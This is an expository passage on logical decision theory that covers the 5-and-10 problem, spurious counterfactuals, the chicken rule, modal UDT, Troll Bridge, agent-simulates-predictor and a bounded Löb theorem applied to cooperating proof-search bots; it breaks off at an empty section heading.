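Orthonormal also asked about an agent that uses an oracle to check one conditional at a time. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out what such an agent does under these assumptions:

- PA is sound, and an oracle tells the agent whether PA proves any given sentence.
- The agent has finitely many actions, and the payoff depends only on the action, not on how the agent chose it.
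- For each action, PA proves the conditional that gives its real payoff.
- For each action, the agent asks about the possible payoffs in a fixed order, and keeps the first one for which PA proves the conditional.
- The agent takes the action with the highest payoff kept. In a tie it takes the action with the higher number.

The oracle removes the gap in line 1. If PA proves a conditional, the agent learns this as soon as it asks the oracle. The order of the agent's questions is part of its code, so PA can prove statements about that order.

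For each action, the agent keeps either the real payoff or the first payoff on its list. If it keeps a payoff other than the real one, then PA proves two conditionals that give different payoffs for the same action, so it proves that the agent doesn't take that action. PA then proves every conditional about the action, including the one for the first payoff on the list.

Now suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent asks about them in the order 5, 0, 10 for the 5 and 0, 5, 10 for the 10. It always keeps 5 for the 5, because 5 is both the first payoff on that list and the real one. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 10, the agent keeps 0 for the 10 and so takes the 5. "The agent doesn't take the 10" therefore follows from its own provability, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem, and the agent takes the 5.

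If the agent uses the order 0, 5, 10 for both actions, the same argument favours the 10. Suppose PA proves that it doesn't take the 5. Then it keeps 0 for the 5 and at least 0 for the 10, and the tie rule favours the 10, as the action with the higher number. So by Löb's theorem it takes the 10. Benson-Tilsen's general theorem gives the result for every order, and only the first payoff on each list makes a difference:

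| First payoff asked about for the 5 | First for the 10 is 0 | First for the 10 is 5 | First for the 10 is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |
| 5 | takes the 5 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |
| 10 | takes the 5 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |

All nine cases have the same world, theory and available proofs. The agent takes the 5 when the first payoff it asks about for the 10 is below both 5 and the first payoff it asks about for the 5.

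An agent that starts every list with the highest possible payoff always chooses the best action. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would keep the highest payoff for that action, just as Slepnev's 2010 agent would base its choice on the million. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the chicken rule, which the next section covers. He also states that no other order guarantees the best result. This is right if payoffs have no upper limit, because his proof needs a possible payoff above the one that tempts the agent. If the only payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, the claim is slightly too strong, because an agent that starts with 10 for the lower-numbered of two actions and with 5 for the other also takes the better one, whatever their payoffs.

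### Where the fault lies

Ian Televan, a commenter on *Decision Theory*, denied that anything had gone wrong. He argued that the program does what it was written to do, which is to return 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, not to find the largest payoff. Demski replied that an agent is supposed to do well, that this program looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't met the problem, and that someone had once seriously proposed something like it. His reply seems fair, but it doesn't settle which part of the design is at fault.

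#### Too much self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen attributes the problem to the agent's knowledge of its own search. Demski likewise says the problem disappears if the agent reasons only about its environment and ignores its own source code. Under Benson-Tilsen's assumptions this would be easy, because the agent could work out what each possible program would earn in its place. He avoids this solution because he wants to study agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction. An agent that ignores its own code can't prove that Nesov's predictor B returns the same output as the agent does.

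A little uncertainty does not protect an agent as ignorance would. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent 95% sure of being in the 5-and-10 problem can go through the whole derivation within that 95%. Uncertainty about hardware can also produce bad expectations. Suppose an agent is confident that it always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It will expect that if it went right, it would be damaged and many other things would go wrong. If that is why it always goes left, it has made a mistake.

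People know a lot about their own choices and still take the 10. Someone certain of taking the 10 might try to imagine the alternative and conclude, "I'd have to be blind!" Demski and Garrabrant find this harmless because the absurd belief is about the worse action, whereas the formal agent's absurd belief is about the better one.

#### The rule that turns proofs into actions

Fallenstein attributes the problem to the comparison between actions. He contrasts Slepnev's agent with a rule of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, under which an agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal. Only the conditional for the action taken then matters, and soundness guarantees that it is true. If the goal is a payoff of at least 7, the agent can prove that taking the 10 achieves it. A misleading proof can't lead it to take the 5, because taking the 5 would make the proof's conclusion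 false.

Such an agent is a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough. With a goal of at least 3, it might take the 5. Fallenstein considers whether realistic agents could avoid the problem this way, since they can rarely prove that an action is the best. But they would probably still want to improve on some default. Fallenstein calls an agent a meliorizer if it has a fallback action and departs from it only when it can prove that another action is better. A meliorizer has to compare actions again, so the failure returns. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer whose fallback is to take the 10.

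*a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* claims more broadly that the problem arises whenever an agent's output depends on proofs about itself. That seems too broad, since the satisficer also acts on proofs about itself and doesn't fail in this way.

#### The wrong kind of "if"

A third view is that "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" isn't a good translation of "if I took the 10, I would get nothing". Benson-Tilsen says logical implication needn't match the intuitive idea, and Demski and Garrabrant say the agent needs "counterlogicals", which are logically impossible suppositions. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* calls them counterpossibles, and treats proof search as one of two attempts to reason with them.

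Slepnev's 2010 agent counts against this view because it uses the same kind of conditional and takes the 10. For any deterministic agent, the "if" part is false for every action but one, so falsehood alone can't be the problem. When a commenter made a similar point, Demski agreed that he had meant "if" parts that are demonstrably false.

But a conditional can mislead even when PA can't refute its "if" part. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. With p for "A() = 1", its equation is

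p ↔ □(p → not □false)

In the table of levels, p is true at level 0 and false at every later level, so the agent takes action 2 and receives 5. PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" because p is true only at level 0, where PA counts as inconsistent. But PA is consistent, so an outside observer would say that action 1 yields 10.

The conditional misleads because supposing that the agent takes action 1 leads to the conclusion that PA is inconsistent, which no action could cause. The other two diagnoses don't fit this case. PA doesn't prove that the agent avoids action 1, so the agent doesn't know too much about its own choice. The agent also doesn't compare payoffs, since it needs only one proof, about the action it would take. The Troll Bridge problem, in the next section, has the same structure.

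## Repairing the decision rule, and the cases the repairs miss

The agent that takes the 5 goes wrong because PA can prove that it won't take the 10, and can therefore prove any claim about what it would get if it did. Nesov recalls finding a way to block this in April 2011. If the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action, which makes the proof's conclusion false. A sound theory has no such proofs, so the agent never acts on this rule. It is usually called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

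### The chicken rule

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev gives the rule to an agent whose oracle reports whether PA proves a given sentence. The agent has finitely many actions and works in three steps:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u for which PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
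3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

Two lemmas show that this agent takes the closed box alone (action 1) in Newcomb's problem. The first lemma is that PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". Both implications follow from the program of U, whatever A is.

By the second lemma, PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". With the first lemma, A() = 1 would give U() two different values, so PA would prove A() ≠ 1. The agent would find this proof in step 1 and return 1, so PA would have proved something false. This can't happen if PA is sound. Step 2 therefore finds 1,000,000 and 1,000, in whatever order the agent tries the payoffs, and step 3 returns 1. In the 5-and-10 problem, the same argument rules out a proof of "if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

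PA can't prove the second lemma, because a theory is consistent if there is at least one sentence it doesn't prove, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

Slepnev first wrote that the forbidden proof would make PA inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. The difference matters for action 2 if step 1 checks action 1 first. If PA proved A() ≠ 1, it could also prove that step 1 finds this proof and returns 1, which is a contradiction. If PA proved A() ≠ 2, it could prove only that step 1 returns 1 or 2. PA would then conclude that step 1 returns 1, and since step 1 does this only when PA proves A() ≠ 1, PA would prove that it proves A() ≠ 1. This would be false, but a consistent theory can prove a falsehood of this kind.

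The table of levels from provability logic shows what the rule does, provided we allow only finitely many payoffs:

| Level | Action | Step that returns it | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | step 1, because every sentence counts as provable | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | step 1, because A() ≠ 2 was true at level 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 and above | 1 | step 3 | 1,000,000 |

The agent takes each action at some level, and at that level, any conditional that gives the action the wrong payoff is false. PA proves only what is true at every level, so it can't prove any of these conditionals. It also can't prove A() = 1, which is false at level 1, but PA+2 can.

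#### Nisan's formula

Nisan gave the same rule to his agent, the formula of PA that he obtained from the diagonal lemma. The agent chooses between cooperating and defecting by the first of these rules that applies:

1. If PA proves that it cooperates, it defects.
2. If PA proves that it defects, it cooperates.
3. If PA proves that cooperating pays a and defecting pays b, for some a larger than b, it cooperates.
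4. Otherwise, it defects.

Nisan assumes only that PA+1 is consistent, rather than assuming soundness. This ensures that rules 1 and 2 never apply, by the reasoning about the second action above. In a world with one fixed payoff for cooperating and another for defecting, PA proves both conditionals from the definition of the world. If PA also proved a different payoff for an action, it would prove that the agent doesn't take that action, and rule 1 or 2 would apply. So rule 3 applies exactly when cooperating has the higher payoff.

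Nisan also has the agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. At level 0, rule 1 makes both players defect, and at level 1, rule 2 makes both cooperate. The conditionals "if I cooperate, I get 1" and "if I defect, I get 0" are true at both levels, so rule 3 applies at level 2 and both cooperate from then on. Nisan's first proof of this used Löb's theorem. Slepnev thought the theorem should be unnecessary, and Nisan later found a proof without it.

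The rules treat the two actions differently, since only cooperation requires a proof that it gives a higher payoff. Nisan therefore checked the same game with the action names swapped. Both players then choose "defect", which is now the action that benefits both.

Rule 3 requires an exact payoff for each action, which is stricter than necessary. AlexMennen, a commenter, suggested that the agent look for a single number a such that cooperating provably yields at least a and defecting provably yields at most a. With this version, the agent can act in some worlds where PA can't prove what the exact payoffs are.

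#### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He is also unsure whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. For agents that use probabilities, the obvious version of the rule is to take any action whose probability is zero. But he notes that in one formal framework for such probabilities, this rule may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

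Outside evidence causes a different problem. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number if and only if it is about to select it. A brain scan could then show that the agent will take the 5. If the agent accepted this as an axiom, it could prove that it won't take the 10, and the chicken rule would make it take the 10. The second lemma doesn't help, because it assumes a sound theory, and an axiom based on a brain scan may be false. With a false axiom, the rule could also make an agent do something terrible just because it had "proved" that it wouldn't.

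### Starting with the best outcome

Modal UDT, which Slepnev presented in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* and Fallenstein developed further, has no explicit chicken rule. In Fallenstein's form, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it goes through the actions. It takes the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If there is none, it takes a default action.

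In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent starts with the payoff 10. Suppose it first checks whether PA proves "if A() = 5, then U() = 10". If PA did, the agent would take the 5 and receive 5, so PA would have proved something false. PA therefore doesn't prove it. The agent then checks "if A() = 10, then U() = 10", which PA does prove, and takes the 10. It never checks whether PA proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

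Soundness guarantees the outcome of the action taken, as it did for the satisficer. Modal UDT in effect tries goals in order, from most to least ambitious.

Some spurious conditionals remain, but they are harmless. If the agent checks the 10 first, PA can prove that it stops there and takes the 10, so PA also proves "if A() = 5, then U() = 10". Slepnev had claimed that the agent finds no spurious conditionals, and Fallenstein corrected this in a comment. The agent either finds none or gets the best possible outcome.

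Slepnev said he could no longer remember why anyone had needed the chicken rule. Fallenstein answered that the 2011 agent looks for only one payoff for each action, so a misleadingly low payoff could stop it from looking further. Demski added that modal UDT implicitly contains a kind of chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, and the agent would want to take it.

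This repair needs a best outcome to start from. Suppose payoffs have no upper limit. The agent considers every theorem of the form "if A() = a, then U() is at least u", takes the action with the highest u, and returns an error if there is no highest u. If PA proves that the agent returns an error, it also proves that the agent takes no action, and therefore proves the conditional for every a and u. There is then no highest u, so the agent does return an error. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent returns an error. The agent therefore returns an error in every world, including one that simply pays 5 or 10.

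### When a stronger theory is enough

The main theorem about modal UDT concerns "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the action taken. Formally, GL must prove that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor runs the agent, because each action then has one payoff.

A world that pays an agent if PA proves that the agent acts is not fair, because two agents can both act and only one get paid. An agent that acts if it can prove that it acts does act, and PA proves this, so it gets paid. An agent that acts unless it can prove that it acts also acts, but PA can't prove this, so it gets nothing.

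For every fair problem that can be expressed in modal logic, there is a true axiom such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get if it searches for proofs in PA plus that axiom. Let the axiom state the outcome of each action, and suppose the best of these outcomes has utility 10. The enlarged theory then proves, for some action, that taking it yields 10, so the search never goes below 10. The search can't stop above 10 either. If it did, the agent would take an action that the theory proves yields more than 10, and since the theory is sound, the action would yield more than 10, which no action does. The agent therefore takes an action that the theory proves yields 10, and by soundness it gets 10.

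An axiom that states all the payoffs practically gives the agent the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger optimality result that Paul Christiano suggested. In a fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision theory that we can write in modal logic, if modal UDT's own axioms can prove what the other theory would do there and what outcome would follow.

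A commenter on the post reduces the axioms further, to a claim of consistency. Every column in the table of levels eventually settles, so for a large enough n, PA+n already proves what the agent needs to know about the problem. The commenter adds that the result should also hold for the version with an explicit chicken rule.

But no single n is enough for every fair problem. Suppose a world has a payoff of 5 for action B and 10 for the other action, where B is the action that modal UDT with plain PA takes in that world. (The diagonal lemma allows this circular definition.) The problem is fair because each action has a fixed payoff. Modal UDT with PA takes B and gets 5, while an agent that takes the other action without any reasoning gets 10.

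If there are two actions and the agent asks about action 1 first, it takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and action 1 from level 2 on. B is therefore action 1, and PA+2 can prove this. Modal UDT with PA+2 takes action 2 and gets 10, but we can define another world that defeats PA+2 in the same way.

One reply to such examples is that the winning agent wins because it has information the losing agent lacks, not because it is wiser. If someone told the losing agent what B was, it would do equally well. This reply seems right for these worlds, and it is consistent with the theorem, which also fixes the problem by adding information.

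### Reasoning about a copy

A third repair removes the agent's own choice from the calculation. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes an agent that numbers its decisions. At decision 7, for instance, it imagines one copy of itself for each available action. Each copy runs the agent's usual program except at decision 7, where it takes its assigned action. If the agent can prove that one of these copies does best, it takes that copy's action.

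The derivation that led to the 5 does not work here, because it needs a proof about the agent's choice to influence that choice, and the copy for the 10 takes the 10 whatever PA proves. PA can then prove the copy's payoff from the program of U.

Part of this idea can be stated exactly, as the method that Benson-Tilsen mentions but avoids. In this method, the agent works out what each possible program would earn in its place. This requires a world in which the agent's place is marked, so that it is clear what to replace. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a construction for agents but doesn't prove that it works or explain how to find everything in the world that depends on the agent.

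This gap is serious in Newcomb's problem. If we replace the call to A that makes the choice but not the one that makes the prediction, the prediction is the same in both copies, and the copy that takes both boxes always gets 1,000 dollars more. The agent therefore takes both boxes, the predictor expects this, and the agent gets 1,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000. If we replace both calls, the agent takes only the closed box.

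Replacing both calls is easy when they are visible in the program. Slepnev stresses that his agent isn't told where its copies are and has to find them by proof, as with Nesov's predictor B. Nesov considered a similar replacement under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and concluded that someone who could find every instance of the agent in the world would already have solved the problem. These agents were meant to do without a "cartesian barrier", a clean separation between the decision process and everything else, but a commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* likewise thought the copies bring one back.

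Random errors don't avoid the difficulty either. One of Slepnev's readers proposed that the agent assume a small probability p that an agent's program is replaced by one that acts at random. Every action then has a nonzero probability, so the agent can use conditional probabilities. But suppose the agent normally takes both boxes, and the errors in the two calls are independent. If an error makes it take the closed box alone, the prediction is still "both boxes" with probability 1 − p/2, so the closed box is almost certainly empty and the agent has no reason to change. It would have a reason if the same error always affected both calls, but Slepnev considered this too strong an assumption.

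### Agents that check their actions in different orders

The chicken rule also creates a problem when two agents have to recognise that they are alike. Suppose two of Nisan's agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the second checks rule 2 before rule 1. Neither rule ever applies in reality, so the difference looks harmless. The table shows otherwise:

| Level | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
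| 0 | defects | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects |
| 2 and above | defects | defects |

At levels 0 and 1, each agent gets −1 when it cooperates and 2 when it defects. PA therefore can't prove that cooperating gets an agent more, so rule 3 doesn't apply and both agents defect. Each gets 0, while two agents with the same order would get 1 each. The agents with different orders do act alike, but PA can't prove it because they act differently at levels 0 and 1.

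Changing how the agent searches doesn't remove the cause. The chicken rule always applies at level 0, and PA can't prove anything that is false there. So what the agent would do after proving a contradiction affects what it can prove about its real choice. Two agents with the same rule, theory and goals can still fail to cooperate because of the order of two lines of code.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows how the same feature can hurt a single agent. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when the troll destroys it is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. In the simplest version, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

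Suppose that the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10. Let C be "the agent crosses", and let T be "if C, then U() = −10". PA can carry out this argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves T, and that C is true.
2. Since the agent crosses, PA also proves "if C, then U() = 10".
3. From these two conditionals, PA proves "not C".
4. By D3, PA can confirm that it has the proof in line 2, so it proves that the agent crosses. That is C.
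5. Lines 3 and 4 make PA inconsistent, so the troll destroys the bridge and U() = −10.
6. Therefore, if PA proves T, then T is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T.

PA is consistent, so it doesn't also prove that crossing yields 10, and the agent stays off the bridge. But that consistency also means the troll would have let the agent cross.

The repairs don't prevent this. They ensure only that PA can't rule out an action, and here PA doesn't rule out crossing. As in the earlier example of an action that yields 10 only if PA is consistent, the agent takes the action only at level 0, and here that is the only case in which the troll strikes.

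Its conditionals do not reveal this. *Third-person counterfactuals* judges agents by the conditionals that PA can prove about them. By this standard, modal UDT is optimal whenever PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. Here PA proves −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so refusing to cross counts as optimal.

#### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* defended the agent with a shorter version of its reasoning. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its theory is consistent. Only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and the agent should not cross. Each step is correct for an agent that never crosses without a proof.

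Demski accepts the agent's refusal to cross in this version, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe. He objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up when it should be uncertain, and that it reasons as if crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. He compares it to a chess player who judges a move by thinking, "I'd have to be insane to play that, so the rest of my moves would be terrible." Such a player may avoid a good move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

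The commenter doubted that anything like this could happen in chess, and denied that the agent controls its own sanity. Someone who jumps off a roof only after falsely proving that it is wise doesn't become insane by jumping. I think the commenter is right that the conditional is reasonable as evidence about the agent. But Demski's objection still applies if the conditional is supposed to describe what crossing would cause, which is how the agent uses it.

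*Troll Bridge* makes the same comparison with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by treating it as evidence about the world. In a standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. In the same way, crossing the bridge would be a sign of inconsistency.

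#### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that weighs risks should be able to cross if it thinks PA is very likely to be consistent. In the probabilistic version, the agent assigns probability 1 to everything PA proves. It crosses if its probability of crossing is zero (the chicken rule again). Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and doesn't cross if there is a tie. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

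Suppose PA proves T and the agent crosses. It then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it can't have crossed for the payoff. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll destroys the bridge. So if PA proves T, then T is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves T, and the agent is certain that crossing is bad.

The agent would refuse to cross even if the loss were only 0.000001 and the gain still 10, however confident it was that PA is consistent. Refusing in that case is hard to defend, because the agent never weighs the small risk against the gain.

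One objection is that real agents don't know everything their theory proves. If the box means only "the agent's search can find a proof", then the system proves only finitely many things, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. *Troll Bridge* claims that the argument needs only an agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Whether the agent finds this proof depends on a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a limit.

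Experience doesn't necessarily help either. An agent could cross at random now and then to learn what happens, but crossing at random is also a bad reason, so the troll destroys the bridge when it does. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that learns from both experience and proofs could cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, then stop for good once it finds the Löbian argument. The post omits the proof for this case. A learning agent that uses no logic can keep crossing if it starts with high enough expectations.

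#### Changing the agent or its theory

Replacing PA with a stronger theory solves the simplest version of the problem. In that version, the payoff depends only on the action and a fixed fact about PA, so the problem is fair and the optimality theorem applies. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that crossing yields 10, and an agent that uses PA+1 crosses. But the agent doesn't cross if the troll instead tests whether PA+1 is consistent.

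Making crossing the default doesn't solve the general problem, because we can change the troll to match. Demski calls this a catch-22, because an agent without some form of chicken rule is open to the misleading proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, which are much more common, but adding the rule leaves it open to the troll. He thinks Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we may have to accept that agents will fail it.

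### Agent simulates predictor

A strong enough theory gave the best result in the fair problems above, but extra strength makes the result worse in "agent simulates predictor", which Slepnev described in 2011. The setup is Newcomb's problem with an agent powerful enough to work out what the predictor has predicted. The predictor is weaker and can't run the agent, but it can prove things about how the agent reasons.

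Once the agent knows the prediction, it knows what is in the closed box. Taking both boxes then pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the closed box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so the agent takes both either way. The predictor can follow this argument without knowing its own prediction, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gives a formal version in two cases. In both, the predictor has an oracle for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. The weaker agent can't prove that any action pays $1,001,000, or that taking both boxes pays $1,000,000. It can prove that taking only the closed box pays $1,000,000, so it does that.

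The stronger agent uses modal UDT with a second-level oracle, which also answers questions about programs that use an ordinary oracle. Its theory is PA plus every true sentence stating that some search never ends, which is enough to settle what the predictor does. ZFC proves that this agent takes both boxes whether the prediction is "both" or "one". The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent's greater ability costs it 999,000 dollars.

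*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* considers whether taking both boxes might be right, since the agent's theory doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. An agent that can't rule out a faulty predictor has some excuse for not relying on it. But the post describes the agent's conditionals as worrying, because the agent proves that taking only the closed box pays 0 and doesn't prove that it pays 1,000,000. If the agent proved both, we could dismiss the 0 as spurious, and if it proved neither, it would at least be uncertain. Instead, as in Troll Bridge, the agent reaches a single, definite answer that looks wrong.

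Others doubt the setup, because an agent much stronger than its predictor could work out the prediction and do the opposite. The agent therefore needs some reason to believe that the predictor is reliable. In the formal version, the predictor is reliable because of how the agent is built. Modal UDT uses whatever it can prove, and the predictor relies on that.

The optimality theorem doesn't apply here, because the contents of the box depend on what ZFC proves about the agent. Two agents can take the same action while ZFC proves this about only one of them. A comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* lists this problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma between players with different payoffs as cases for which the approach had "no good story". The stronger agent would do better if it ignored the prediction, but its decision rule doesn't allow it to ignore a proof.

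## Limiting the length of the proofs

If PA has no proof of a sentence, an unlimited search for one never ends. A program that must always halt therefore needs a proof budget k, the maximum length of the proofs it considers. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) measures length in symbols, because a three-line proof could have a first line too long to fit on any computer.

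Only finitely many strings have at most k symbols, so the search ends, but the size of k can change the result. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the example of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. Against DefectBot, CupodBot cooperates when k = 10, because ten symbols are too few to prove anything about DefectBot. When k is a billion, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

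To reason about such a search in PA, we need a formula for provability within k symbols. We write □ₖP for "some number codes a proof of P that has at most k symbols". Unlike □P, we can check this formula with a finite search, because k lets us calculate an upper bound on the code numbers of such proofs. PA can formalize this check, so for any particular k and P, it proves □ₖP if □ₖP is true and refutes it otherwise.

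The limit complicates the derivability conditions. D2 let us combine a proof of P → Q with a proof of P to get a proof of Q. If the two proofs have a and b symbols, the combined proof has a + b symbols and a few more, so it may exceed the limit even when both original proofs are within it. We therefore have to keep track of proof lengths in any argument about a bounded search.

### What a failed search establishes

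Suppose a program searches for a proof of P with at most k symbols and finds none. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse at this point:

- P has no proof with at most k symbols.
- "Not P" has a proof with at most k symbols.
- The theory proves "not □ₖP".

For example, let P be "0 = 0" and let k be 2. P has three symbols, so no proof of it fits in two. But "not 0 = 0" is false, so a sound theory can't prove it at any length. PA does prove "not □₂(0 = 0)" by checking every string of one or two symbols, but that proof is much longer than two symbols.

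If the search fails, PA proves "not □ₖP", because the search is a finite calculation. But that proof may be longer than k symbols, so another program with the same budget may be unable to prove that the search failed.

### Löb's theorem with a budget

The usual form of Löb's theorem shows that a proof exists but not that it fits within a budget. Critch proved a version that keeps track of length, in a 2016 preprint that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. It concerns a formula p(k) with a free variable k, such as "the agent with budget k cooperates":

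Suppose the theory proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof with at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) holds. If f is computable and grows fast enough, there is a number K such that the theory proves p(k) for every k greater than K.

The free variable is essential because it lets a single proof, with some fixed number N of symbols, cover every k. To get a proof for a particular budget k, we add a few lines that replace the variable with the numeral for k. Critch counts about 2N + log k symbols in the resulting proof, which is less than k once k is large enough.

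This count depends on assumptions about how efficient the theory is:

- **Computable functions.** The theory can represent all of them, as PA can.
- **Short numerals.** The theory can write k with about log k symbols. A proof that contained the usual numeral, with its k strokes, would already exceed the budget k. Binary notation avoids the problem, and the language of arithmetic can imitate it. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, uses terms such as (1 × 2 + 0) × 2 + 1 for 5, which is 101 in binary.
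- **Abbreviations.** A proof may introduce a short name for a long expression, so that it writes out the expression only once.
- **Cheap checking.** If P has a proof with n symbols, the theory can prove that fact with at most E(n) symbols, for some computable function E. The theory must also prove this about itself, which is the bounded form of D3.

The function f must eventually exceed every multiple of E(c × log k), for every constant c. Critch thought it reasonable to expect E to be linear for practical theorem provers, so that checking a proof twice as long takes about twice as much work. Critch and colleagues assume that E is linear. Any f that grows faster than log k is then enough, such as f(k) = k.

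The proof follows Löb's, with a length attached to each box. Take f(k) = k and a linear E. Let m be the square root of k, rounded down, and let n be E(m). A version of the diagonal lemma that leaves k free gives a formula L(k) for which the theory proves L(k) ↔ (□ₘL(k) → p(k)). For all large enough k, the theory then proves:

1. □ₘL(k) → (□ₙ□ₘL(k) → □ₖp(k)), by the diagonal lemma and D2, since m + n plus a multiple of log k is less than k
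2. □ₘL(k) → □ₙ□ₘL(k), by the bounded form of D3
3. □ₘL(k) → p(k), from lines 1 and 2 and the assumption □ₖp(k) → p(k)
4. L(k), from line 3 and the diagonal lemma
5. □ₘL(k), because line 4 has one proof for all large k, and putting in a particular k costs only about log k symbols, which is less than m
6. p(k), from lines 3 and 5

### DupocBot against itself

DupocBot(k) is a version of FairBot that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its own copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, written □ₖp(k), then DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. PA can prove this implication, □ₖp(k) → p(k), for every k from the text of the program. By the bounded Löb theorem, there is a K such that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its own copy for every k above K.

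The theorem shows that K exists but doesn't give its value. If the limit on proof length is very small, two DupocBots defect, because even the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates" is longer than the limit.

Most people wrongly predict defection at every budget. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them initially gave the right answer with a valid argument. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science, and around 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion. People usually reason that proving one program cooperates seems to require a proof that the other does, which requires another proof about the first, and so on forever. The proof of the bounded theorem avoids writing out this series because the formula L(k) refers to its own provability through its code number, which keeps the proof short.

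The order in which the program tries proofs affects how long it runs but not what it does. The time an alphabetical search takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the search happened to start with the right proof, both programs would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a DupocBot with a better search method could play itself on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem.

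Two programs can also cooperate when their source code and budgets differ. Critch proves this for programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that their opponent cooperates, provided that they search further when the opponent's source code is longer. Otherwise, an opponent's budget could be so large that writing it down would exceed the program's own budget. DupocBot(k) has the same limit however long its opponent's source code is, so the general theorem doesn't cover it directly.

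The same method works for some programs that make random choices. Critch and colleagues describe a DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For q = 0.9 and a large enough budget, the probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 0.8, or at least 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

A proof budget doesn't protect an agent from misleading proofs. Take Demski and Garrabrant's agent from the 5-and-10 problem. For the version with budget k, let M(k) be the misleading sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". The first lines of the earlier derivation show that PA proves □ₖM(k) → M(k) for every k. So above some threshold for k, the agent always finds a proof of M(k) and takes the 5. This makes precise their condition that the search must run long enough.

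The argument in the simplest version of Troll Bridge also works with limited proof lengths, because each step lengthens a proof by an amount we can bound. But if the troll only looks for proofs of a contradiction up to a fixed length, PA can prove that the troll will find none, and an agent that can search long enough proofs crosses.

### A theory with proved length bounds

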